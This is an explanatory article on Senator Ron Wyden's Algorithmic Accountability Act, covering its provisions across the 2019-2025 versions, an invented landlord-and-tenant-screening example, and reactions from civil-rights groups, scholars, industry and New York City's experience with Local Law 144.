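# How Ron Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act Has Been Received and Criticised

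## What the bill requires and how it changed between 2019 and 2025

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is a proposed United States law about the software that helps companies decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It would require large companies to study how that software affects people, before and after they start using it, and to send part of their findings to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, both Democrats, introduced versions in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, none of which has become law.

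When Wyden introduced the first version in the Senate, he called it "a critical first step" against biased or discriminatory algorithmic decisions (Congressional Record, 2019). Introducing the latest House version, Clarke focused more on delegation, objecting that companies with power over the most basic parts of people's lives "choose to offload the final decision to AI systems" that are too often biased (Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke, 2025). She said the bill aims to make large companies assess the automated systems they use and sell, show the public when and how companies use them, and let consumers make informed choices about automated decisions.

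### Four introductions

Wyden and Senator Cory Booker introduced S. 1108 on 10 April 2019, and Clarke sponsored the House counterpart, H.R. 2231. The Senate bill died in committee, according to *US SB1108* (2019) on the legislation tracker LegiScan. The sponsors introduced a heavily rewritten version, S. 3572 and H.R. 6580, on 3 February 2022, according to the legal blog Privacy World (2022). Its Senate version also stalled in committee. Wyden introduced a third version, S. 2892, on 21 September 2023, but it expired when that Congress ended.

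The current bills are S. 2164, which Wyden introduced on 25 June 2025, and H.R. 5511, which Clarke introduced on 19 September 2025. The Senate bill went straight to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, and the House bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's page for the Senate bill, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), listed no further action at the start of September 2026, and its page for the House bill listed none at the end of August. No hearing or vote has come to light since.

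The House bill began with 21 cosponsors and now has 30. In the Senate, the number of sponsors, counting Wyden, went from two in 2019 to ten, then twelve, then eight. All the sponsors of the current bills are Democrats, and Republicans control both chambers. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Who and what the bill covers

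The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), defines an automated decision system broadly, as any system, software or process that uses computation and whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". The term is wider than "AI" because it covers a spreadsheet formula that ranks applicants as well as machine learning. It excludes only "passive" infrastructure that has no influence on the outcome, such as web hosting or data storage.

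The bill covers the software when somebody uses it for a critical decision, meaning one that has a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to certain services and opportunities, or on their cost, terms or availability. These are education and training, employment, essential utilities (including internet access and transport), family planning, financial services, health care, housing and legal services. The FTC could add comparable services by rule. The bill defines a "consumer" as an individual, so job applicants and prospective tenants count even if they haven't bought anything.

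A company is a covered entity if it falls under the FTC's jurisdiction and fits any of these descriptions:

- It uses an automated system to make critical decisions, and over the previous three tax years it averaged more than $50 million a year in gross receipts or had more than $250 million in equity value.
- It uses an automated system to make critical decisions, and it handles identifying information about more than one million consumers, households or devices in order to develop or deploy such systems.
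- It uses an automated system to make critical decisions, and a company that meets either of those size tests substantially owns, operates or controls it.
- It supplies an automated decision system that it built for one of those companies' critical decisions, or reasonably expects one of them to use that way, and it has more than $5 million in average receipts or more than $25 million in equity value.
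- It fitted one of these descriptions at some point in the previous three years.

The dollar figures would rise with inflation. The bill's reach is also narrower because the FTC Act exempts banks and federal credit unions from the FTC's jurisdiction. The bill would not cover a bank's own loan-scoring model, though it could cover a non-bank mortgage lender's.

In an invented example of how the lower threshold works, Northfield Homes, a landlord with $80 million a year in receipts, buys a tenant-screening score from RentGauge, a firm with $12 million in receipts and files on 600,000 renters. Northfield meets the first test. RentGauge is far too small to meet it, but it meets the $5 million test because it sells to Northfield. Northfield would have to tell RentGauge that Northfield is a covered entity, which is how a small supplier would learn that the bill applies to it too. Both firms would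 then owe assessments, RentGauge for the scoring software and Northfield for its whole procedure, which includes the score, the cut-off, and whatever a leasing agent does with them.

### What the companies must assess

Under the bill, an impact assessment is an ongoing study of a system and its effects on consumers that begins before deployment. Northfield must first describe the process that the score will replace, such as a leasing agent reading applications, and any known harms of that process. This requirement is easy to overlook but sensible, because the score's error rate means little to someone who doesn't know how well the agent performed.

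Each company must also define what counts as successful performance, evaluate the system under test conditions and again in real use, and compare the two, or explain why it did not. Wherever it has the information, it must evaluate whether performance differs by race, colour, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status or veteran status, including combinations of these. A landlord that does not record race might estimate it from a proxy such as ZIP codes, and would have to document the method. These tests produce evidence relevant to disparate impact cases, in which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The bill does not set a standard that systems must meet, such as a maximum gap in performance between groups.

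The rest of the file covers privacy and security, the origin and quality of the data, staff training, and whether the company should rule out certain uses. The company must also assess how far it gives people notice, a way to opt out, and a way to contest a decision. This requires only an assessment, so a company that offers none of them could truthfully record that.

Nearly every requirement is qualified by "to the extent possible". A company that cannot meet one must record what it tried and why it fell short. The bill lists some acceptable reasons, such as that the company lacks information about another firm's software or that demographic data is too sensitive to collect. If RentGauge had receipts of $4 million and little equity value, it would have no obligations under the bill, and Northfield could record that its supplier had not explained the score.

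The companies carry out these assessments themselves. To the extent possible, and as often as necessary, they must "meaningfully consult" people inside the firm, such as employees and ethics teams, and independent people outside it, such as technology experts and advocates for affected groups. The bill lists an independent audit, an examination by a party with no stake in the system, as one way to consult. Northfield could instead invite comments from a tenants' union. It would have to record what the union recommended, which recommendations Northfield declined to adopt, and why.

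If the assessment identifies a likely material negative impact with legal or similarly significant effects on people's lives, the company must "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" it in a timely manner. The bill clearly allows for some harm to remain, because the company must document which impacts it left unmitigated and the "non-discriminatory, compelling interest" that justifies doing so. That is a demanding standard to justify in writing, but the disclosure rules determine whether anyone outside the company would read the justification.

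### What a rejected tenant could learn

Suppose Northfield tests its score and finds that the score rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same record of paying rent, because it counts eviction cases that courts later dismissed. Northfield stops counting the older cases, keeps the recent ones, and records its reasons. It then turns down an applicant named Dana.

Three sets of documents are now relevant to her case. The first is the full assessment, which Northfield must keep for three years after it stops using the system. Under section 4(c), Northfield doesn't have to show the assessment to the FTC or the public, apart from what goes into the summary report. The second is the summary reports themselves. Northfield files one with the FTC before it first uses the system and another every year. The third is a searchable public repository, which the FTC would build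 from a "limited subset" of the summary reports and update every quarter.

| Fact about the screening | Northfield's own file | Summary report to the FTC | Public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield uses automation to choose tenants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web page for appeals or opting out, if there is one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sources of the data | Yes | Yes | To the extent possible |
| Type of metric for judging performance | Yes | Yes | To the extent possible |
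| Test results, including differences by race | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Harm that Northfield found, and its remedy | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Reasons for leaving some harm in place | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Outside advice that Northfield rejected | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Dana's score and why she was rejected | Not required | Not required | Not required |

So Dana could look up Northfield and find that it screens tenants automatically, perhaps that it draws on court eviction records, and where to appeal if Northfield has an appeals page. She might not learn that RentGauge made the score, since the bill leaves it to the FTC to consider "what information, if any" to publish about the specific software. She would not learn about the dismissed cases, which is the one fact that might help her. (An older federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, separately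 entitles her to a notice if the landlord rejected her because of a screening report.)

The "not required" entries reflect only the bill's minimum requirements. The FTC could demand more information in the summary reports where it judged that information essential to consumer protection. It could also publish more than the listed items, although it would have to consider how to minimise commercial risk to the companies. Northfield could also choose to publish its whole assessment, as long as it protected people's privacy.

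The FTC would know about the racial gap and what Northfield did about it, but might not know why Northfield stopped halfway. It could probably still demand the full file in an investigation, because section 4(c) only limits what "this Act" requires and the bill preserves the agency's other powers, though the text doesn't settle this. Northfield could file its first summary report and switch the system on without waiting for approval. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements before anyone sells or uses it.

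### Timetable and enforcement

Most of this would take years. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the FTC would have until 1 January 2029 to write the detailed rules, in consultation with federal science and standards officials, industry, academics and civil-rights advocates. The rules would take effect two years after the FTC issued them, so on 1 January 2031 if it used all its time. It would have to build the repository within 180 days of issuing the rules, by 30 June 2029, but would not have to open it to the public until 180 days after they took effect, on 30 June 2031. The public could therefore wait four and a half years to search the repository, even if the FTC met its deadlines. A first annual report on general trends would be due by 1 January 2032. If the FTC issued the rules earlier, the later dates would also be earlier.

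The FTC and state officials would enforce the bill. Section 9 of the U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, with the penalties that the FTC Act provides. State attorneys general, and other officers authorised by their state, could sue on behalf of residents. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and the FTC could join the case. Anyone who knowingly gave a company substantial help in breaking the rules would also be liable, and no private contract could waive the bill's duties.

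The bill requires the FTC to hire at least 50 people for a new Bureau of Technology within two years of enactment, and allows it to hire 25 more for the enforcement division of its consumer-protection bureau. It authorises funding for both groups, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Individuals could not count on being able to sue under the bill, because section 9 contains no private right of action, a provision letting affected people go to court themselves. It does not expressly forbid such suits, but federal courts rarely infer a right to sue where Congress has named other enforcers. Dana's best hope under the bill would be to persuade the FTC or her state's attorney general to act. She would keep any claims she has under other laws, including state and local ones, because section 11 rules out preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

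### From 2019 to 2025

Most of this design dates from 2022. The 2019 bill was closer to a privacy law. It applied to "high-risk" systems, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists some of the criteria: security or privacy concerns, personal information about a significant number of people, or systematic monitoring of a large public place. The bill would have required companies to examine these systems and their training data for effects on accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It would also have required a separate "data protection impact assessment" for high-risk information systems that made no decisions.

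| | 2019 bill | 2022 bill |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A "high-risk" automated decision system or information system | Use of an automated decision system in a critical decision |
| Outside consultation | "If reasonably possible" | "To the extent possible", with a record of advice taken and refused |
| Reporting to the FTC | No regular report | Mandatory summary report, before deployment and every year |
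| Publication | Optional, at the company's discretion | A limited set of facts in a public repository |

The 2022 change of trigger matters because it would shift the argument for a company's lawyers from whether a system is risky enough to what it helps to decide, which is easier for an outsider to check. The change in reporting matters at least as much, because a company could have met all the 2019 requirements without the FTC ever hearing of it.

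The Senate bill changed little in the next two rounds. The definitions, thresholds and main duties in U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) are the same as in the 2025 Senate bill. The House text did change in 2025. H.R. 5511 has its own official title, which includes the phrase "certain algorithms". Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments* summarises the bill as built around the "covered algorithm", a process using machine learning, natural language processing, AI or similar techniques. If that summary is accurate, the House bill might not cover the spreadsheet formula that the Senate bill would, and the two chambers would have to agree on a definition before either bill could become law.

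## Civil-rights groups and scholars: support for the bill, doubts about self-assessment

Civil-rights, privacy and consumer groups back the bill mainly because it would show people which companies use software to judge them. Many scholars who study algorithms welcome it for the same reason, but they doubt that a company will look hard for faults in its own system. New York City has enforced a narrower law on hiring software since 2023, which gives some evidence of how such rules work.

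### The supporters' case

A rejected applicant often doesn't know that software played a part, so she can't contest its role. Regulators and lawmakers also can't act on harms that companies never measure or disclose. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the bill a way to shift the "vast information imbalance" between individuals and those who use AI systems, in a statement published by the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke. Willmary Escoto of the digital-rights group Access Now similarly complained in the group's *Algorithmic decision-making in the U.S. needs accountability* (2022) that the firms that deploy these systems "usually answer to no one".

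The racial-justice group Color of Change is more concerned with the results. Its interim director, Portia Allen-Kyle, spoke of Black people wrongly rejected for jobs, denied loans or charged higher prices, and called bias checks "a necessary step". In the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports described the bill as a foundation that would help researchers and policymakers identify who is affected and how.

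Some endorsements overstate what the bill would do. Access Now praised a "repository for consumer contestation", but the repository would link to a company's appeals page only if the company had one. In its statement, the Anti-Defamation League complained of social media systems that spread hate, but these mostly fall outside the bill's list of critical decisions.

Senator Ron Wyden's office listed sixteen endorsers in 2023, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, the engineering body IEEE and US PIRG. Clarke's office listed six in 2025: AI For the People, Color of Change, the Consumer Federation of America, Demand Progress, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Only Color of Change and EPIC appear on both lists. A different office issued each list and may have asked different groups, so the absence of the other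 fourteen from the 2025 list doesn't show that they changed their minds. EPIC says it has supported the bill since 2019 (EPIC, 2025).

### What Kaminski and Selbst wanted changed

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst praised the first bill in the *New York Times* in May 2019. But according to *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (MacCarthy, 2019), they also wanted stronger enforcement, a clearer statement that algorithmic bias is illegal, more public input and more transparency.

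Later versions of the bill changed most on transparency. Kaminski and Selbst accepted that full publication could expose trade secrets and help people game the systems, and suggested an FTC report as a compromise. The 2022 rewrite added an annual FTC report, along with the summary reports and the repository, but companies could still keep the full assessment private.

The changes on public input are smaller. Kaminski and Selbst thought the duty to consult outsiders "if reasonably possible" was too narrow. The new wording, "to the extent possible", is not much stricter. Companies must now record the advice they reject, but they still choose whom to consult. On enforcement, the sponsors added 75 FTC staff but did not add a private right of action.

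The bill still does not state plainly that algorithmic bias is illegal. This may not matter much in ordinary cases, because discrimination laws already apply to algorithms. MacCarthy points to the federal housing department's 2019 action against Facebook over housing advertisements, brought under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. The omission matters more where the law is unclear, for instance when a system shows advertisements for well-paid jobs to fewer women than men. Under the current bill, a company could measure such a gap, report it to the FTC, and still not know whether it was unlawful.

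MacCarthy also warned that the proposed improvements "might be the enemy of the good", because even the weaker bill had little chance in a Republican Senate. The sponsors strengthened the bill anyway, and it hasn't passed, so nobody knows whether a weaker one would have done better.

### Why companies might comply only on paper

Selbst developed his doubts about enforcement into a longer argument in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He says impact assessments are meant to make developers think about harm while the system is still easy to change, and to create a record of what they decided and why, which courts and lawmakers can use later.

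The record is useful because discrimination cases often depend on a company's reasons. Selbst gives the example of an employer whose hiring model disadvantages a protected group but is better than the traditional interviews it replaced. The employer will probably win in court unless an applicant can show that it should have used a fairer model. Showing that requires facts only the employer has, such as why it trained the model to predict sales rather than length of service, whether it tried other data, and what the alternatives cost. At present the employer has little legal reason to test alternatives or write any of this down.

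Regulators therefore need the company's knowledge, but they can't easily get it with a fixed questionnaire because they don't yet know what to ask. Selbst's example is the Canadian government's assessment for its own agencies, which has about 60 mostly multiple-choice questions. One asks whether the system uses personal information, but a "yes" doesn't show whether that information made the decisions fairer or less fair. Selbst therefore prefers open questions that require designers to explain their choices, though these also let the company decide how much to explain.

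Selbst expects companies to use that freedom badly, often without meaning to. He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that employers responded to vague discrimination laws by creating personnel offices, diversity posts and training courses. These often did little for equality, but judges came to accept them as evidence of compliance. Selbst thinks the same could happen with impact assessments. Staff whose job is to protect the company would treat a question about fairness as one about legal risk, and write whatever minimised that risk. He doubts that hiring outside assessors would solve this, because they would depend on the industry for their income and want a reputation for being friendly to it.

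Selbst still favours assessments. He thinks only companies that already care about the first goal will meet it, but the second doesn't need full compliance. A regulator reading a hundred mediocre assessments of hiring software could still learn which tests companies run and which they skip. He also expects a few companies to do more than the law requires and others to copy them. Stricter rules might be better eventually, but Selbst argues that lawmakers writing them now would be working "partly in the dark". He concedes that reformers may get "only one bite at the apple", in which case a stopgap law would be a mistake.

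Edelman's evidence concerns employment law, so applying it to algorithms is a prediction, though a plausible one for this bill, which qualifies nearly every duty with "to the extent possible". The bill also does less for Selbst's second goal than it first appears to, because the summary reports can leave out a company's reasons for tolerating some harm, and Selbst most wants policymakers to learn from those reasons.

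The reasons would at least exist in the company's own file. If Dana, the rejected tenant in the earlier example, sued Northfield under the Fair Housing Act, her lawyers could ask the court to make Northfield hand the file over. The file could help her more than anything in the public repository. But Northfield's lawyers would know this too, and might advise the company to write as little as possible.

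### Who decides what counts as an impact

The research institute Data & Society had raised Edelman's work within days of the first bill's introduction. Its *Accountable Algorithmic Futures* (2019) welcomed the bill but warned that flexible rules could become "a meaningless checklist" if companies decided how to comply. It also noted that Congress was leaving most of the details to the FTC, including how thoroughly a company must describe its system and what it must do about the results. The 2022 rewrite partly addressed this by listing the required tests and records in the bill itself.

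A harder problem is that a company has to choose what to measure. Data & Society's 2021 report *Assembling Accountability* distinguishes impacts from harms. In hiring, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that somebody unfairly misses out on a job. The difference in error rates is only a stand-in for that harm. Metcalf and colleagues (2021) write that what counts as an adequate assessment is a contested outcome "shaped by fraught power relationships".

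The choice matters most when software works as intended and still causes harm. Suppose RentGauge's score counted dismissed eviction cases against applicants, and did so equally often for Black and white renters. A comparison by race would find no difference, even though the score would be turning away people whom a court had cleared. The bill covers more than group differences, but if Northfield never thought to check for dismissed cases, its assessment might omit them.

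Data & Society's remedy is to involve a wide range of people, especially those the software affects, in deciding what to measure. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022), in *Obligations to assess*, found that the 2022 bill does some of this, because its duty to consult gives advocates for affected groups a chance to describe discrimination in terms other than statistics. They judged the bill stronger than its 2019 version, mainly for its mandatory reports and more detailed requirements. They also thought it paid much more attention to affected communities than the European Union's AI Act, although both rely heavily on companies' own checks.

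Oduro and colleagues note that the bill requires companies to test for differences between groups but doesn't specify a method. Many companies would probably use the four-fifths rule, an old guideline from US employment law. Under this rule, a result is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. The rule is easy to compute but, they write, lacks a clear empirical basis. They don't consider the lack of a specified method a failure, and expect lawyers, engineers and affected communities to work out better ones. This is optimistic if companies settle on their methods before then, since each could pick the one that suits it.

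These scholars have professional ties, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among separate groups would. Metcalf and Moss worked on both Data & Society's 2021 report and the 2022 comparison, and Selbst is a former colleague of theirs.

### The case against relying on audits

The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants stronger limits on the technology industry, is more sceptical of the whole approach. Its *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) names the bill as one of several proposals that rely on audits, impact assessments and access to data. It accepts that more openness about algorithmic systems is valuable, but objects that such rules regulate procedure but not the business itself, so large companies can treat them as another cost.

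AI Now gives several reasons for this. There are no agreed standards for an algorithmic audit, so the company or its auditor can choose to examine the least threatening issues. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and other big companies have been eager to help design the tools and have launched their own. Companies can also easily cut in-house scrutiny, as Microsoft did when it laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023. AI Now argues that adding more public participation could make things worse by asking the people with the fewest resources to do unpaid work that makes a harmful product look legitimate. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the reliance on outside auditors "a fairly weak foundation".

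AI Now prefers "bright-line rules" that forbid certain practices outright. It also sees more use in inspections that test a company against a specific legal standard, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel site Trivago. The bill sets no such standard for bias, so an FTC official could more easily establish that Northfield had failed to run a test than that its score was too biased to use.

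Selbst and AI Now agree on most of the weaknesses but disagree about what happens after an assessment law passes. Selbst expects the information to help lawmakers write better rules, while AI Now fears that lawmakers will consider the problem solved and stop. AI Now's worry about spending the available political effort on procedure seems reasonable, given that the bill has not passed in more than seven years. But to write a ban, lawmakers have to know what to prohibit, and they often don't know this for tenant scores or medical software.

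### A test in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 goes further than the federal bill in requiring an independent audit. The City Council passed it in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Critics objected from the start, and an opinion piece in the Gotham Gazette argued that it would "give the green light" to employers who use biased tools.

The law covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it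 will assess. Candidates can ask what data the tool collects and where the data comes from. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose Northfield uses software to choose whom to interview for leasing jobs, and the software selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is then 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70.

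Northfield's ratio of 0.70 is below the 0.80 of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Northfield could publish the ratio and keep using the software, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. With only 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, but with 1,000 in each group it almost never would.

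For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (just under 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Even when an employer had posted an audit, applicants could have trouble finding or using it.

The study can't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only if employers rely on a tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a human conclusion. Northfield could say that its recruiters give the interview as much weight as the score, and then publish nothing. An outsider can't distinguish this from a violation, which is why the researchers called the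 result "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't apply to them, so the published audits are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

The city had the power to find out more but mostly didn't use it. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied largely on complaints, and it received two in the two years to June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software, staff misdirected 75% of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances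 of potential non-compliance. The large difference suggests that the department was missing a lot, though the potential violations were not proven.

### What carries over to the federal bill

The two measures differ in ways that sometimes favour the city law:

| | Local Law 144 | 2025 Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Hiring and promotion | All critical decisions |
| Software covered | Tools that largely determine the decision | Systems whose result serves as a basis for it |
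| Who examines the system | An independent auditor | The company |
| What they test | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Performance overall and by group, plus privacy, data quality and other harms |
| Personal notice to applicants | Required | Not required |
| Public results by group | Required | Not required |

The city's experience is not direct evidence against self-assessment, because the city law doesn't use it. It shows that requiring an independent auditor achieves little when employers can decide that they don't need one and officials rarely check. Replacing the federal bill's self-assessments with audits would therefore not be enough to make it work. (Some later bills do require outside auditors.)

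The federal bill would make it harder for companies to exempt themselves. Northfield's argument about its recruiters would probably fail, since a score that counts as much as the interview is still "a basis" for the decision. The bill's revenue tests also depend on figures that the FTC can check. Like the city, the FTC would still have trouble telling whether a large company missing from the repository was breaking the law or just didn't use such software. The penalties would be much higher, since the FTC Act allows more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of a rule.

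Of the weaknesses in the city's law, its reliance on complaints most clearly applies to the federal bill. People rarely complain about software they don't know exists, and the city received only two complaints even though its law requires employers to notify candidates. The federal bill doesn't guarantee that notice, so the FTC could expect even less help from the public. Its 75 new staff would have to search every industry the bill covers for companies that had failed to file a required report.

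## Industry and policy analysts: what the bill should cover and what it would cost

Business groups have objected less to impact assessments in general than to how many systems the bill would cover and how its duties would work. The friendliest response came from the software industry's trade group, BSA (2023), which called assessments for high-risk AI "the right overall approach" but doubted that the bill was workable. It wanted rules that reflect the different roles of developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it.

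The bill draws that line only roughly. RentGauge and Northfield would both work from the same list of tests, and the FTC would decide which tests apply to each firm. Because the bill accepts missing information as an excuse, both firms could skip the same test and still comply, RentGauge because it can't see whom Northfield rejects and Northfield because it can't see how RentGauge built the score. BSA makes a good point, though its members also have an interest in a clear division, because they sell to other businesses and would rather not answer for what their customers do.

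The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), the largest American business lobby, opposed the bill outright in a letter to a House subcommittee. It objected that the bill covered "all automated decision systems, rather than just high-risk applications" and that companies would have to wait for FTC approval. Both claims were wrong, because the 2022 bill, like the current one, applied only to critical decisions and required a report before deployment but not approval. The Chamber also wanted Congress to wait for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to finish its risk-management framework, which the institute published in January 2023.

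The bill's sponsors reply to such complaints that it avoids licensing and new liability. They are right that it requires no licences and that a biased result would not in itself break the new law. But a company that skipped an assessment, or made no attempt to fix a serious harm it had found, would face FTC penalties that it doesn't face today.

Neither BSA nor the Chamber appears to have commented on the 2025 versions, whose main duties have barely changed since 2022. The online-business group NetChoice attacked a different Senate bill, the Algorithm Accountability Act, which is about social-media feeds, in *Another Bill to Break Free Speech on Social Media Is Here*.

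### Whether software faces a stricter standard than people

Joshua New made a more detailed case against the 2019 bill in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. New's main objection was that the bill covered only automated decisions. New argued that if a decision can seriously harm someone, it shouldn't matter whether a person or an algorithm makes it. Singling out algorithms, in New's view, would discourage companies from using AI even where it helps.

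The current bill deals with part of this by making Northfield review how its leasing agents chose tenants before it replaces the agents with a score. Mökander, Juneja and colleagues welcomed this comparison with human decisions in *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), because human judgement has biases too.

But a landlord who keeps using leasing agents does not have to do an assessment, however badly the agents choose. Northfield might therefore keep a biased manual process to avoid the paperwork, which is roughly what New feared. There are still reasons to treat software differently. One agent's prejudice affects a few buildings, while hundreds of landlords may buy the same score, so an applicant with a wrongly low score could be rejected for every flat in town. Software is also easier to test, because RentGauge can run last year's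 applications through its score again, which nobody can do with a leasing agent.

### Which systems the bill would reach

New also thought the 2019 definition of "high-risk" was far too broad. It would have covered any large system holding data on customers' gender, even one a clothing shop used only to divide up its floor space. The 2022 rewrite fixed this by focusing on critical decisions, which don't include how a shop divides its floor space.

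MacCarthy read the 2019 definitions as covering advertising, search engines, fraud detection and the algorithms that platforms use to find hate speech and terrorist material. A platform might have had to check whether its filters flagged one racial group's posts more often than another's, and justify any difference. The current bill mostly doesn't cover content moderation, because losing a social-media account isn't on its list of critical decisions.

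It is harder to tell whether the bill covers advertising. Showing a job advertisement mainly to men may or may not affect women's "access to" employment, a phrase the bill requires the FTC to define. The 2019 bill required companies to "reasonably address" what they found. MacCarthy thought the FTC could use those words to make advertisers give men and women about the same chance of seeing a job advertisement, which would be "a substantial intrusion into the ad marketplace". This looks less likely now, because the current duty to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" a harm is softer. Even so, new commissioners could read the bill more broadly than their predecessors did. For example, the bill covers the cost of transport, but a ride-hailing company couldn't be sure whether its fares counted.

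MacCarthy also asked how much the bill would add to existing discrimination law. Companies often already test for disparate impact to limit their legal risk, and look for alternatives that serve the same purpose with less harm. MacCarthy's example is Amazon, which trained an experimental recruiting tool on past hiring data and found that it rejected women disproportionately. Amazon fixed some of the causes but couldn't fix others, so it abandoned the tool.

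For a company that already does this, the bill would mainly add record-keeping and reports. But Amazon tested its tool under the threat of legal action, and part of that threat weakened in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. People can still sue where the law allows it, but a separate duty to test would add more now than in 2019.

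### Software that keeps changing

Developers constantly release trial versions, small fixes and added features. New argued that assessing each release separately would be unworkable and that the 2019 bill gave no guidance on the problem. The current bill requires continuous assessment and one report a year. It also requires the FTC to publish guidance and templates, and allows it to set different requirements for different stages of development.

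The bill requires a company to file an extra report before it deploys a "new" system, but doesn't say when an update makes an old system new. If RentGauge retrained its score every month, it might have to file one report a year or a dozen, depending on the FTC's rules. The EU's AI Act requires a fresh check only after a "substantial modification", and Congress could copy that test.

### Company size and cost

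New saw little sense in exempting most companies if the risk of harm is serious. Mökander and colleagues sympathised with the exemption but thought it exposed people to unnecessary risk. They also feared that large companies would contract out their decisions to small ones.

The bill's lower threshold for suppliers only partly solves this. It covers RentGauge because RentGauge sells to Northfield. If RentGauge sold only to small landlords, neither RentGauge nor the landlords would be covered, even if together they turned away thousands of people. And if Northfield had a letting agency with $4 million in receipts choose all its tenants, the bill doesn't make clear whether Northfield would still have a process to assess. Exempt companies may send the FTC a report voluntarily, but they have little reason to.

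Supporters of a threshold argue that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. The bill has no official cost estimate because the Congressional Budget Office normally produces one only after a committee has approved a bill. The nearest figure is for the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission expects to cost between €23,850 and €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*.

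If an American assessment cost a similar $40,000, it would equal 0.05% of Northfield's $80 million in receipts and 0.33% of RentGauge's $12 million. For a supplier just above the $5 million threshold, it would equal 0.8%, or more if the supplier had several products. These figures are rough because the EU sets technical requirements that the bill doesn't, while the bill requires consultation and yearly reports.

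### Publishing results, and New's voluntary alternative

On secrecy, New was closer to the civil-rights groups than to the Chamber, and wanted companies to publish their assessments with trade secrets removed. Few consumers would read them, but an organisation such as Consumer Reports could turn them into recommendations, and companies would then compete to look safer. The repository added in 2022 would only partly allow this, because without test results researchers couldn't tell which landlord's score was fairer.

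New preferred a scheme in which the FTC would publish voluntary guidance on good assessments. A company that had followed the guidance would be presumed to have meant no harm if the FTC later found that its system had harmed consumers, and it could also get 30 or 60 days to fix the system. A company that had done no proper assessment, or that missed the deadline, would face enforcement.

The bill includes the guidance but not the protection. The protection would matter only to a company that expected the FTC to catch it, and New York City's experience suggests that few companies would expect that from a regulator that waits for complaints. A presumption of good intent would also help little in a disparate impact case, which doesn't depend on intent. And Northfield could fix its score within the 60 days without offering Dana, the rejected tenant, a flat. The scheme would make more sense if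 the FTC were already bringing many cases over algorithms.

### Faults that remain from 2022

Mökander and colleagues preferred the bill's starting point to the EU's. The bill starts with the decision and covers any software that helps to make it, so nobody has to argue about whether a product is really "AI". The House bill may have lost some of this advantage in 2025 by moving to "covered algorithms". All the faults that Mökander and colleagues found are still in the Senate text.

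The bill's most obvious omission is government agencies, which are outside the FTC's jurisdiction. Mökander and colleagues give the example of local authorities that use software to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect or abuse, and few private companies make decisions that serious.

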